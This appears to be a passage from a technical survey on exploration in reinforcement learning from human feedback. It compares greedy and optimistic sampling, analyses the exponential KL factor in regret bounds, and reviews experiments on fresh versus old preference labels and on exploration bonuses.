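The labels must also cover the answers that $\pi'$ writes, although $\pi'$ wrote none of the labelled answers. For this, Wu and colleagues use the bound from the section on pessimism. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL penalty keeps a policy's probability for any answer within a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$ of the reference policy's. The bound holds because the ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{r/\tau}$ divided by its average over the reference policy's answers, and both the numerator and the average lie between 1 and $e^{1/\tau}$. It applies to the true best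 policy and to every greedy policy that the learner could produce, so none of them can write an answer that the reference policy never writes. An ordinary bandit problem has no such limit, because its best policy always picks one option.

Because $\pi'$ and the greedy policy are each within a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$ of the reference, they are within a factor of $e^{2/\tau}$ of each other. Small errors on the greedy policy's pairs therefore imply small errors on the pairs that matter, up to that factor.

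### The exponential factor

Wu and colleagues state the bound with a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$, but their proof for the Bradley–Terry model ends with $(4/\tau)\,e^{2/\tau+1}$, which is much larger. The last column of the table gives the lowest probability with which the reference policy could write an answer that the best policy writes half the time.

| $\tau$ | Factor in the theorem | Factor at the end of the proof | Minimum share of the reference policy's answers |
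|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 80 | 27% |
| 1/3 | 20 | 13,000 | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | $5 \times 10^{10}$ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.02 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ | $10^{46}$ | 1 in $5 \times 10^{21}$ |

At $\tau = 1$ the reference policy regularly produces every answer that matters. At $\tau = 0.02$ it could still produce them all in principle, but no project could collect enough labels to see an answer that appears once in $5 \times 10^{21}$ samples.

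The factor also determines how many rounds pass before the bound is informative. With rewards between 0 and 1, a greedy policy's shortfall is always below 2, so regret over $T$ rounds can't exceed $2T$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the theorem's factor alone is larger than $2T$ for the first 11,000 rounds, even before it is multiplied by the eluder coefficient and the logarithm. The factor from the proof is larger than $2T$ for the first 26 billion rounds.

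Wu and colleagues did not settle whether the exponential factor is necessary, but a simple case suggests that some of it is. Let $\tau = 0.1$, and let a prompt have two answers with rewards 0 and 1. The reference policy writes the better answer once in 22,000 attempts, while the best policy writes it half the time. Suppose the fit gives equal rewards to answers nobody has compared. The greedy policy then copies the reference policy, and the better answer appears in a pair only about once in 11,000 rounds. Until it appears, the learner loses 0.069 per round, for an average total of about 760. An optimistic policy would treat the unseen answer as possibly worth 1 and write it half the time from the start. A greedy fit might also favour the unseen answer by chance, but the algorithm does not ensure this.

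The factor depends on the range of rewards divided by $\tau$, so the assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1 affects the result as much as $\tau$ does. If people prefer the best answer over the worst one 98% of the time, the range is 4 instead of 1, and at $\tau = 0.1$ the factor rises from 22,000 to $2 \times 10^{17}$. Dividing the rewards and $\tau$ by the same number leaves the factor unchanged.

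Li and Yan, in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best KL weights for OpenAI's InstructGPT. The factor for InstructGPT also depends on the range of its reward model's scores, which would have to be below about 0.05 for the factor to be as small as it is at $\tau = 1/3$.

For general preferences the range is not a problem. The equilibrium policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its win rate divided by $\tau$, and a win rate can't exceed 1. But the proof must also bound errors in the opponent's policy, and its final factor is about 130,000 even at $\tau = 1$.

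### What the greedy policy contributes

The greedy policy is not essential to this argument. If the reference policy wrote both answers in every pair, the same steps would work, and they would lose one factor of $e^{1/\tau}$ instead of two. Wu and colleagues' theorem for fixed data is a version of this. A greedy policy fitted once to old labels comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy if the number of labels is at least

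$$\frac{6}{\tau}\,e^{2/\tau+1}\;C\;\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ measures how poorly the old pairs cover pairs of answers from the reference policy. If the reference policy wrote all the old answers, $C$ is about 1. With 1,000 candidate reward functions, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives about 120,000 labels at $\tau = 1$ and $8 \times 10^{13}$ at $\tau = 0.1$.

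The theory therefore relies on the reference policy for exploration. The proofs also don't show that many labelling rounds are better than one large round, since the guarantees for the two cases have almost the same constants. In practice the greedy policy's answers should help, because they are more likely to include those the best policy favours.

The fixed-data theorem is compatible with the earlier proof, in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, that a plain maximum-likelihood policy can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, because the two make different assumptions. The earlier proof has no KL penalty, so the policy can put all its probability on a barely tested answer whose estimated reward is too high by chance. Wu and colleagues' theorem includes the penalty and also requires the labels to cover whatever the reference policy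 writes.

The lower bounds for online learning don't conflict with the theorem either. Li and Yan construct a trap for VPO that lasts about $\tfrac12 e^{R/\tau}$ rounds for rewards up to $R$, which a bound with a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$ would allow. Their example with a weak reference policy uses the same pairing as Wu and colleagues, but it needs a reward range of at least 2. Xie and colleagues' proof that passive exploration can fail covers 134,000 rounds at $\tau = 0.01$, where $e^{1/\tau}$ is about $3 \times 10^{43}$. These results all allow a greedy policy to do badly for a very long time and then improve quickly.

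### Simulations with six answers

Wu and colleagues tested the theory on random problems with six possible answers, linear rewards, five-dimensional features and $\tau = 1$, repeating each run five times. In the Bradley–Terry runs, the second answer always came from the reference policy, and the first came from either the greedy policy or an optimistic one, whose bonus was the linear uncertainty width multiplied by 0.3 or 0.5. Regret grew at about the same rate for both, but the greedy policy's total was slightly higher as the rounds accumulated. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the worse constant in the greedy bound.

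Greedy sampling should do best in this regime. If the reference policy writes the six answers equally often and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then at $\tau = 1$ the greedy policy writes each answer between about 7% and 35% of the time, whatever the estimates are, so every pair comes up regularly. Wu and colleagues also ran the greedy policy with $1/\tau$ at 2 and 3, and it still converged. At 3, the least favoured answer could come up only about 1% of the time, but that is still much more often than a language model writes some good answers.

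The simulation with general preferences is weaker evidence. Computing the enhancer took too much computation, so Wu and colleagues instead ran a tournament among answers from the greedy policy and used the winner as the second answer. Like best-of-$n$, a tournament does not favor uncertain answers, so this comparison does not test optimism.

### How optimism removes the exponential factor

Logarithmic regret does not require greedy sampling, since Zhao, Ye and colleagues had already proved it for an optimistic policy in 2025. According to Wu and colleagues, that proof assumes the learner observes each answer's reward directly, instead of a comparison.

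Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend the result to comparisons and to a family of penalties that includes KL. This is the same group of researchers. In each round of their optimistic algorithm, the current policy writes one answer and the previous policy writes the other, as in Li and Yan's method. The bonus for an answer is its uncertainty width relative to what the current policy writes. For the KL penalty, the regret is at most of order

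$$\frac{1}{\tau}\; d\; \log(NT/\delta).$$

The leading factor is 10 at $\tau = 0.1$, compared with 22,000 for the greedy policy, and 50 at $\tau = 0.02$, compared with $5 \times 10^{21}$.

The difference comes from the step that involves $\pi'$. If the estimated reward is at least as high as the true reward for every answer, the average squared error over $\pi'$ is no larger than the average over the current policy, whose answers are the ones that get labelled. An optimistic policy generates overrated answers too often, so the labels are collected where the errors are. With greedy sampling, the estimated reward for an answer may be too low, and the policy then rarely generates it, as in the example of the answer that appears once in 22,000 attempts. The proof needs a factor of $e^{2/\tau}$ to cover that possibility.

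An optimistic learner needs the uncertainty width in every round, and no one can compute that exactly for a language model. Developers therefore have to choose between optimism, which has a good bound but can only be approximated, and greedy sampling, which they can run but whose bound is useless at small $\tau$.

### Sampling where the policy is most sensitive

Wu, Shi and colleagues' second algorithm does not use the width. Under any penalty in their family, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer by some increasing function $h$ of the reward. Where $h$ is steep, a small error in the reward changes the policy a lot, so the algorithm samples answers in proportion to the steepness of $h$. In some rounds, it also favours high estimated rewards when sampling one answer and low ones when sampling the other, in case the estimates are badly wrong.

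How much exploration this adds depends on the penalty. For KL, $h$ is an exponential, whose slope equals its value, so the most sensitive answers are those the greedy policy writes most. The tilted policies then add little exploration. At $\tau = 0.1$, they are the greedy policies for KL weights of about 0.09 and 0.11. With KL, the algorithm therefore relies almost entirely on passive exploration.

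Another penalty adds a chi-squared term to KL, so it penalizes large departures from the reference more than KL alone does. If the main policy makes an answer $x$ times as likely as the reference does, the sampling policy scales its reference probability by $x/(1+2x)$, before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. If the main policy makes one answer ten times as likely and leaves another unchanged, the first answer's scaling factor is only 1.4 times the second's. The sampling policy therefore stays much closer to the reference than the main policy does, which provides the exploration.

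Wu, Shi and colleagues prove that the shortfall of the resulting policy is of order $1/T$, with no exponential factor for KL. But the proof describes the limit as $T$ goes to infinity, when the estimate is already close to the truth. It doesn't establish how many rounds are needed before the rate applies, so it doesn't rule out a long initial period in which a rare answer stays undiscovered.

Wu and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible answers and 25 reward features, using two penalties other than plain KL. The sensitivity method did best, and the greedy policy was competitive with both of the new algorithms. They attribute the greedy policy's performance to the randomness that the penalty leaves in it. In a further comparison, both penalties gave smaller shortfalls than KL. Each shortfall is measured against the best policy under its own penalty, so a smaller one doesn't show that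 the answers were better.

### Bounded regret for the top-ranked answer

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that logarithmic regret understates how quickly greedy methods learn, because it holds them to a stricter standard than many users need. A policy has zero regret under the KL objective only if it gives every answer the right probability. Kang instead takes the answer that the fitted reward ranks highest and measures how much worse it is than the truly best answer. In the three-answer example from the first section, where A, B and C have rewards 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, this regret is zero as soon as the estimate ranks C first, even if the greedy policy still writes C 20% of the time instead of the optimal 56%.

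Kang proves that, under this measure, greedy online training has bounded total regret, however many rounds it runs. For fixed data from the reference policy, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of labels, so reducing it to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

The proof assumes that, for every candidate reward function, the best answer to each prompt beats every other answer the reference policy can write by at least some fixed margin. Once the estimated reward is accurate enough relative to this margin, it ranks the best answer first. The probability that it doesn't falls exponentially as labels accumulate, so the sum of these probabilities stays finite however many labels are collected.

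Kang defends the margin as a restriction to cases where the best answer is better by an amount that people would notice. This is reasonable for a short list of candidates but hard to accept for free text. A good paragraph has many near-copies that differ by one word, and the reference policy could write them all. The margin requires every one of them to be clearly worse than the best version. Two answers tied for best would also violate the condition.

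Exploration in Kang's version comes from the randomness of the greedy policy, which writes all the answers in each comparison. If centred rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, the greedy policy's probability for any answer stays within a factor of $e^{2B/\tau}$ of the reference policy's. With $B = 0.5$, this is the same $e^{1/\tau}$ as before. So although bounded regret means that the total stops growing, that total may still be very large when $\tau$ is small. The regret measure also ignores the quality of the answers people see while labelling. It assumes that someone can find the highest-scoring answer among all possible texts, a search that best-of-$n$ sampling only approximates.

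### Exploring first, then exploiting

Without a KL penalty, a greedy learner has no built-in randomness, so its exploration must come from elsewhere. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that chooses from a fixed set of items, such as several language models, for each incoming prompt. Each item has its own unknown weights on the prompt's features, and people's comparisons between pairs of items follow the Bradley–Terry model.

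Lu and colleagues' algorithm begins with an $\epsilon$-greedy stage, in which the learner usually exploits its current estimates but explores with a small probability $\epsilon$, and then switches to pure exploitation. The early stage must roughly rank all the items, because a comparison shows only how two items rank against each other. They derive the best value of $\epsilon$ and the best time to switch, and prove that the average regret per round falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The total therefore grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the usual rate without a KL penalty. They count regret for only one item in each pair, much as the proofs about enhancers count it only for the main agent.

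The final estimates also use labels from both stages, and Lu and colleagues derive confidence intervals for them. They report that the method beat upper-confidence-bound strategies, a form of optimism, and they used it to rank language models on medical anatomy questions.

This design works better for choosing among ten models than for training one. A learner that tries the ten models at random soon has a useful label for each. A random draw from all possible texts would almost always be gibberish, so in RLHF the random answers have to come from a language model, and the reference policy is the obvious candidate. The speed of learning then depends again on the share of the reference policy's answers that are good.

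## What repeated labelling gains without an exploration bonus

Anthropic and Meta paid people to label answers in repeated rounds well before anyone had proved that greedy sampling can be enough. Neither company added an exploration bonus to the reward or subtracted an uncertainty width from it, so their policies were greedy. Their records show how comparisons change as a policy improves, but not how much each part of the pipeline contributes. Controlled tests, mostly on smaller models, come closer to measuring the gain from having labellers judge recent answers instead of old ones.

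### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages of labelling at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and at each turn picked the more helpful of two replies.

1. The starting model wrote the answers for the first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons.
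2. For the next 52,000, the team used best-of-$n$ sampling, usually with $n = 16$, and ranked the answers with a reward model fitted to the first set.
3. Over about five weeks, the team trained a new policy roughly once a week, put it in front of the crowdworkers and collected another 22,000 comparisons.

The third stage followed the opposite reasoning to pessimism. The reward model was least reliable at high scores, where it had seen few examples. A policy trained to maximise the score writes high-scoring answers, so labelling them corrects the reward model where it is most often wrong.

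Bai and colleagues also noted that reinforcement learning made the policy's answers less varied, which would limit the variety of the comparisons. They therefore deployed several snapshots at once, from different rounds and different points in training. They say only that this "perhaps" made the data more diverse.

The policies' answers lost variety even though the policies had moved far from the starting model. Xiong and colleagues point out that the KL divergence in Anthropic's training could exceed 25, whereas best-of-16 sampling can't produce a divergence above about 1.8.

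Meta ran a similar schedule for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches of comparisons, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last as Meta recruited more annotators. The last three batches supplied 45% of the 1.4 million labels. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared answers from two versions of the model sampled at varying temperatures, and rated how strongly they preferred the winner. Meta also put answers from the newest version and its predecessor in the same batch, which checked for regressions and added some variety.

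Over this period Meta trained five successive versions of the model. For the first few it used only rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains the latest policy on its own best-of-$n$ answers. Later it added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL weight of 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones.

At such small weights, the regret bound for greedy sampling is uninformative. Meta also used results on held-out prompts to decide when to stop PPO, which it did after 200 to 400 steps, so its policies probably never reached the exact solution that the proofs assume.

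Training only on fresh answers may make a model worse at some tasks. Up to the third version, Meta trained each model only on answers written by the previous version, and the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines of poetry. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

### Comparisons became closer under greedy training

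Both companies found that labellers' choices became harder to predict. Anthropic's final reward model, trained on all three stages, predicted the labeller's choice in 74% of held-out comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. A chart in Llama 2's appendix shows that, over successive batches, annotators more often rated the winner only "negligibly better" or were unsure, and less often rated it "significantly better". Meta calls the increase in near-ties dramatic and attributes it to better models, since annotators struggle to choose between two good answers.

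Other changes happened at the same time. Meta asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move to harder ones, and its reward scores show that prompts did become harder on average. At Anthropic, the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved. They also had half as many comparisons from the third stage as from the first, so the reward model had less training data on the newer answers.

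Neither company penalised uncertainty, so pessimism cannot explain either trend. A greedy policy that is repeatedly optimised towards the same high scores produces closer comparisons even without pessimism. Closer comparisons are not necessarily less informative, because two evenly matched answers make an informative pair if their features differ.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much information a label carries, as Anthropic's figures illustrate. Suppose the reward model was perfect and all pairs within a stage had the same gap. An accuracy of 74% then implies a gap of 1.05, and 67% implies a gap of 0.71. If the newer answers differed as much as the old ones but were more evenly matched, each new label would carry about 15% more information than an old one. If the gap shrank because the answers had become more alike in every respect, each new label would carry only about half as much.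 To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would have had to measure how different the answers were.

Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the crowdworker chose the weakest preference, so their data leave out many of the closest pairs, including any informative near-ties between very different answers. Meta kept near-ties, but its helpfulness model predicted the annotators' choice in only 55% of them, compared with 81% of pairs with a clear winner.

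### What the companies' own comparisons establish

Llama 2 improved with each version, but Meta had no comparison model trained without the new labels, and the later versions also benefited from larger batches, different prompts and, eventually, PPO. The size of the improvement also depends on the judge. GPT-4 preferred the last version to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, whereas human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of comparisons, judged 31.5% to be ties and preferred ChatGPT in the rest.

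In a controlled experiment at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues trained one policy from the 44,000 first-stage comparisons and another, with identical settings, from an equally large mixture containing about 15,000 comparisons from each stage. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained from the mixture, so its extra quality didn't come from having more labels.

This is among the best evidence that labels on newer answers are more useful than labels on old ones, since people supplied the labels and judged the results. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-16 sampling. The prompts in the two runs also differed, and the later crowdworkers may have been better labellers.

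The new labels did not eliminate over-optimisation either. As the weekly policies trained, crowdworkers' ratings rose but did not match the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the discrepancy to the policy's answers shifting away from those in the training data.

### Refreshing data in newer models

More recent developers have described refreshing parts of the pipeline other than the policy's preference labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes retraining a reward model over several rounds, each time looking for new pairs that resemble ones the model got wrong or judged with low confidence. This directs labelling towards uncertainty, much as the theory recommends, but it improves a reward model and involves no policy that changes between rounds.

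ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a simple way to avoid uninformative pairs. Before labellers rate several answers to a prompt, the developers filter out answers that are too similar in wording or meaning. The latest reward model then proposes a ranking for the labellers to start from. This saves time, but labellers who rely on the proposed ranking may repeat the reward model's errors.

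Alibaba's *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model that operates computers. After each training run, the developers collect new demonstrations for tasks the model still fails and remove reinforcement learning tasks that it always or never completes. If a model completes a task with probability $p$, the outcome has variance $p(1-p)$, the same formula as the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, so the model can learn most from tasks with mixed results. Supervised training always restarts from the same checkpoint, so improvements carry over between runs only through the data.

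### A test with equal label budgets

Xiong and colleagues ran an early controlled test with a reward model, UltraRM-13B, in place of human labellers. They started with a 3-billion-parameter model and used UltraRM-13B's score to measure success as well. The offline methods received 77,000 comparisons collected in advance. The iterative method received 25,000 of these and used its remaining 52,000 labels on new pairs over three rounds. The reference policy wrote one of the two answers in every new pair, and no part of the method estimated uncertainty.

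Two of the offline methods generate new answers without asking the labeller about them. The simpler one is rejection sampling optimisation (RSO):

1. Fit a reward model to the old labels.
2. Have the reference policy write many answers, and keep a selection that resembles what the best policy for this reward would write.
3. Use the fitted reward model to label pairs of the kept answers, and train on these pairs with DPO.

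With $\tau = 0.1$ and a reward gap of 1 between a typical answer and the best one, the selection step would keep only about one answer in 22,000. Xiong and colleagues' *multi-step* version lowers the KL weight gradually, so that each policy needs to change only a little to reach the next. With 11 steps, it would keep about 40% of the answers at each step. Their calculation shows that new answers can help even when the reward estimate never changes, because they move the policy closer to the one implied by the existing estimate.

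| Method | New answers | New labels | Labeller's score, familiar prompts | Labeller's score, other prompts | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No | No | 0.27 | −0.21 | not given |
| Offline DPO | No | No | 2.15 | 1.71 | 241 |
| RSO | Yes | No | 2.25 | 1.89 | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | Yes | No | 2.59 | 2.41 | 240 |
| Three rounds of new labels | Yes | Yes | 2.67 | 2.46 | 263 |

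Training with three rounds of new labels beat offline DPO by 0.52. Multi-step RSO, which used the same total number of labels but collected no new ones, beat it by 0.44. The new labels gave an advantage of only 0.08 over multi-step RSO, the best method that reused a learned reward. On prompts from a different dataset, the advantage was 0.05.

GPT-4 also compared each method with offline DPO on 100 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, the method with new labels scored 65% and multi-step RSO scored 57%. On prompts from the other dataset, they scored 59% and 60%. Each score has a sampling error of about three or four points, so GPT-4's judgements don't clearly show which method is better.

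Each round achieved a higher score than the last at the same KL divergence, but some of that improvement may reflect longer answers. The average length rose from 161 after the first round to 243 after the second and 263 after the third, and reward models often favour longer answers. Length can't explain the advantage of multi-step RSO over offline DPO, because their answers were about equally long.

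In a larger test, Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, using best-of-8 sampling to choose answers. They scored it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. The trained model won 30.5% of comparisons, or 24.2% after a correction for answer length. The corrected win rate rose to 34.8% with a stronger reward model, better-filtered prompts and additional prompts written with GPT-4's help, but no new way of exploring.

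Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a recipe for this approach in *RLHF Workflow*. They train a stand-in labeller on pooled open-source preference data, then alternate between generating answers, labelling them and training with DPO. They suggest that a stand-in trained on old data can still help because a model that judges answers generalises better than one that writes them, so the writing model can learn from the judge's labels.

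They cite an earlier model that reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with a labeller of only 0.4 billion parameters. But the labeller's accuracy limits how much repeated labelling can gain. Dong and colleagues' best labeller chose correctly in 98% of ordinary chat comparisons and only 66% of a harder set. As a policy's answers become more alike, more of its comparisons may resemble the harder set.

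### How often the answers need refreshing

These experiments left open whether three rounds are enough or whether a policy should refresh its data continuously. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varying the number of training steps between refreshes. At each refresh, the model that writes the training answers receives the latest weights. This happens only before training begins in the offline case and after every step in the fully online case.

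For ordinary requests, the researchers scored several answers to each prompt with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and paired the best with the worst. For mathematics, they checked the answers with a program and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which reinforces answers that score above the average of a group written for the same prompt. None of these methods uses an exploration bonus, so all the variety in the answers comes from random sampling.

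| Training | Steps between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 27.3 | 21.3 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.2 | 38.3 | 53.7 |
| DPO | 100 | not given | not given | 58.9 |
| DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | not given |
| DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 58.1 |

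The AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected win rates in per cent, and Math500 is the percentage of problems solved. Refreshing the answers made a large difference, but refreshing them at every step added almost nothing. The 1.5-point difference between refreshing every 10 steps and every step could be chance, since the standard errors with the GPT-4 judge are 1.0 to 1.5 points. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps did as well as refreshing every step.

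This supports training in rounds instead of continuously, though the rounds were much more frequent than a team of human labellers could manage. The training run for ordinary requests lasted 1,500 steps, so refreshing every 10 steps means about 150 rounds, which would take nearly three years at one round a week. The result for mathematics is more encouraging for projects with few rounds, but answers there have a fixed standard of correctness, so no human preference needs to be estimated.

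The comparison shows only a limited amount about fresh labels, partly because the reward model never changed. By Xiong and colleagues' definition, this is offline learning. The new answers let the policy learn more of what the reward model already contained, but they couldn't reduce the uncertainty about what people want.

Second, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference policy fixed in some runs and updated it along with the model that writes the answers in others. Some of the gain could therefore come from the looser KL penalty under a moving reference instead of from fresher answers.

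### When a model's own answers are poor training data

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that fresh answers can also be worse to train on than old ones. They trained three models for two rounds, each round using either the model's own fresh answers or UltraFeedback, an existing dataset of answers from a mixture of other models. The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pair, so a difference between labellers couldn't explain the result.

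The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Two figures for Zephyr are approximate because they are calculated from reported gains and ratios.

| Training data, in order | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr (7B, supervised training only) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Old | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Fresh | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Old, then old | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
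| Old, then fresh | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Fresh, then old | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 gained more from its own answers in every case. Zephyr did best with the old data first and its own answers second, but it did worse with two rounds of its own answers than with two rounds of old data. Phi-2 hardly improved with either source. At win rates near 6%, a benchmark of 805 prompts has a sampling error of nearly one percentage point, so Phi-2's apparent losses from its own answers are weak evidence that those answers harmed it.

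Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to two stages of training, in which a model first needs diverse examples and later needs good examples close to what it writes itself. Coverage theory gives a similar explanation, because answers from stronger models can expose a weak model to features that its own samples lack.

Zephyr's results support this account. Its own answers added 12.5 points after a first round on old data, compared with 5.6 points when training started with them. The old data had in effect supplied the exploration. But the old answers may have helped because they were better, more varied, or both, and this experiment doesn't separate the two.

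### How much fresh data accounts for

These tests don't estimate uncertainty, so the difference between training on old answers and training on fresh ones is the gain fresh data can bring without an exploration bonus. The table shows that difference as a share of the total improvement over the starting model. The gains are in points on each experiment's own scale.

| Experiment and measure | Gain from old answers | Gain with fresh answers | Share due to fresh answers |
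|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, labeller's score | 1.88 | 2.40 | 22% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, Math500 | 6.3 | 11.3 | 44% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | 25.9 | 55.8 | 54% |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama-3, two rounds | 3.2 | 19.9 | 84% |
| Sun and colleagues, Zephyr, old data then fresh | 15.7 | 25.2 | 38% |
| Sun and colleagues, Phi-2, two rounds | 0.6 | −0.3 | none |

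Fresh data's share of the improvement ranges from nothing to more than four-fifths, depending on how well the old answers suit the model. Llama-3 had little left to learn from UltraFeedback and gained 0.1 points from a second round of it. Xiong and colleagues took their old pairs from a fine-tuned version of the 3-billion-parameter model they were training, and offline DPO already achieved most of the improvement.

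Fresh data also helps in two ways. Fresh answers help a policy follow the existing reward estimate, and fresh labels improve that estimate. Only the second effect bears on whether a cautious policy slows learning by leaving the reward uncertain. Multi-step RSO isolates the first effect, and in Xiong and colleagues' test its gain over offline DPO was 85% of the gain from new labels. If the two methods are otherwise comparable, improving the reward estimate accounted for the remaining 15%, which is about 3% of the total improvement over the starting model.

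That estimate is probably low for a large human labelling project. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, a reward model supplied consistent judgements, and the policy had only three rounds to reach answers that the old labels covered poorly. Anthropic's comparison at equal dataset size avoids part of this problem, because both policies were trained against reward models and only the labels and prompts differed. The newer labels produced a clear advantage.

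Attributing a gain to an exploration bonus therefore requires a baseline that also trains on fresh answers, with the same labeller, number of labels and treatment of the reference policy. A comparison with offline DPO would credit the bonus with the gain from fresh answers, which was about 30 points in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment. With standard errors of 1.0 to 1.5 points on each win rate, two runs have to differ by about three or four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

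## Experiments that add an exploration bonus

Four papers compare a loop that uses an exploration bonus with the same loop without one. Xie and colleagues (2024) tested XPO. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025, a different group from the Anthropic researchers) tested COPO and SELM in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*. Chen and colleagues tested SE-POPO and XPO in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested DEPO.

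All four groups ran three labelling rounds on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used a reward or preference model in place of human labellers, and their baseline without a bonus was iterative DPO. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after the third round. A cell is blank where the paper's main text does not give the figure.

| Method | Tested by | Starting model | Stand-in labeller | Prompts per round | Without bonus | With bonus | Gain |
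|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Xie and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, supervised training only | Pair preference model (8B) | 20,000 | 27.3 | 29.4 | 2.0 |
| XPO | Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, supervised training only | GRM reward model (8B) | | 36.1 | 38.2 | 2.1 |
| SE-POPO | Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, supervised training only | GRM reward model (8B) | | 36.1 | 40.1 | 4.0 |
| DEPO | Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, supervised training only | GRM reward model (8B) | | 36.1 | 41.6 | 5.4 |
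| SELM | Bai and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | PairRM (0.4B) | about 20,000 | 22.2 | 24.3 | 2.1 |
| COPO | Bai and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | PairRM (0.4B) | about 20,000 | 22.2 | 26.9 | 4.7 |
| SELM | Bai and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM (0.4B) | about 20,000 | 33.2 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| COPO | Bai and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM (0.4B) | about 20,000 | 33.2 | 35.5 | 2.4 |

Every bonus improved results by 1.5 to 5.4 points. For the Llama-3 models, the loop without a bonus gained 10 to 26 points over the starting model, and adding the bonus increased that gain by 8% to 23%.

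Researchers who tested their own method found gains of 2.0 to 5.4 points, while those who tested someone else's found 1.5 to 2.1. The newer methods may be better, but developers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The table leaves out Zhang and colleagues' results for XPO and for SE-POPO's bonus because they nearly duplicate Chen and colleagues' figures.

Chance could explain most of the individual gains. Xie and colleagues warn that training runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points in win rate, and five of the eight gains are smaller than that. Some gains also share a baseline. The three with a baseline of 36.1 are probably measured against the same run or a nearly identical one, and each of Bai and colleagues' two baselines is used for two methods. If a baseline came out low by chance, every gain measured against it is too large. Only Zhang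 and colleagues report a ± value (about 0.6 on this benchmark), and they don't state how many runs it covers or whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error.

None of the four groups tested VPO or the general exploratory bonus.

### XPO in 2024

Xie and colleagues added an exploration bonus to the loss in Dong and colleagues' iterative DPO recipe. The baseline and XPO used the same starting model, prompts, labeller, KL weight (0.1) and number of answers per prompt (two), and both measured the KL penalty from the original reference policy in every round. They differed only in the weight on the bonus, which was zero in the baseline. In XPO it was $10^{-5}$ in the first round, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ in the second and zero in the third.

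On AlpacaEval 2, XPO was 1.1 points behind the baseline after the first round, 1.0 ahead after the second and 2.0 ahead after the third. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, it was 0.5 behind, then 3.1 and 2.3 ahead.

The first round is a useful check on noise. The starting model wrote all the answers in that round, so the bonus could not yet have changed which comparisons the labeller saw. Any gap between the runs with and without the bonus at the end of that round comes only from the extra term in the loss and chance.

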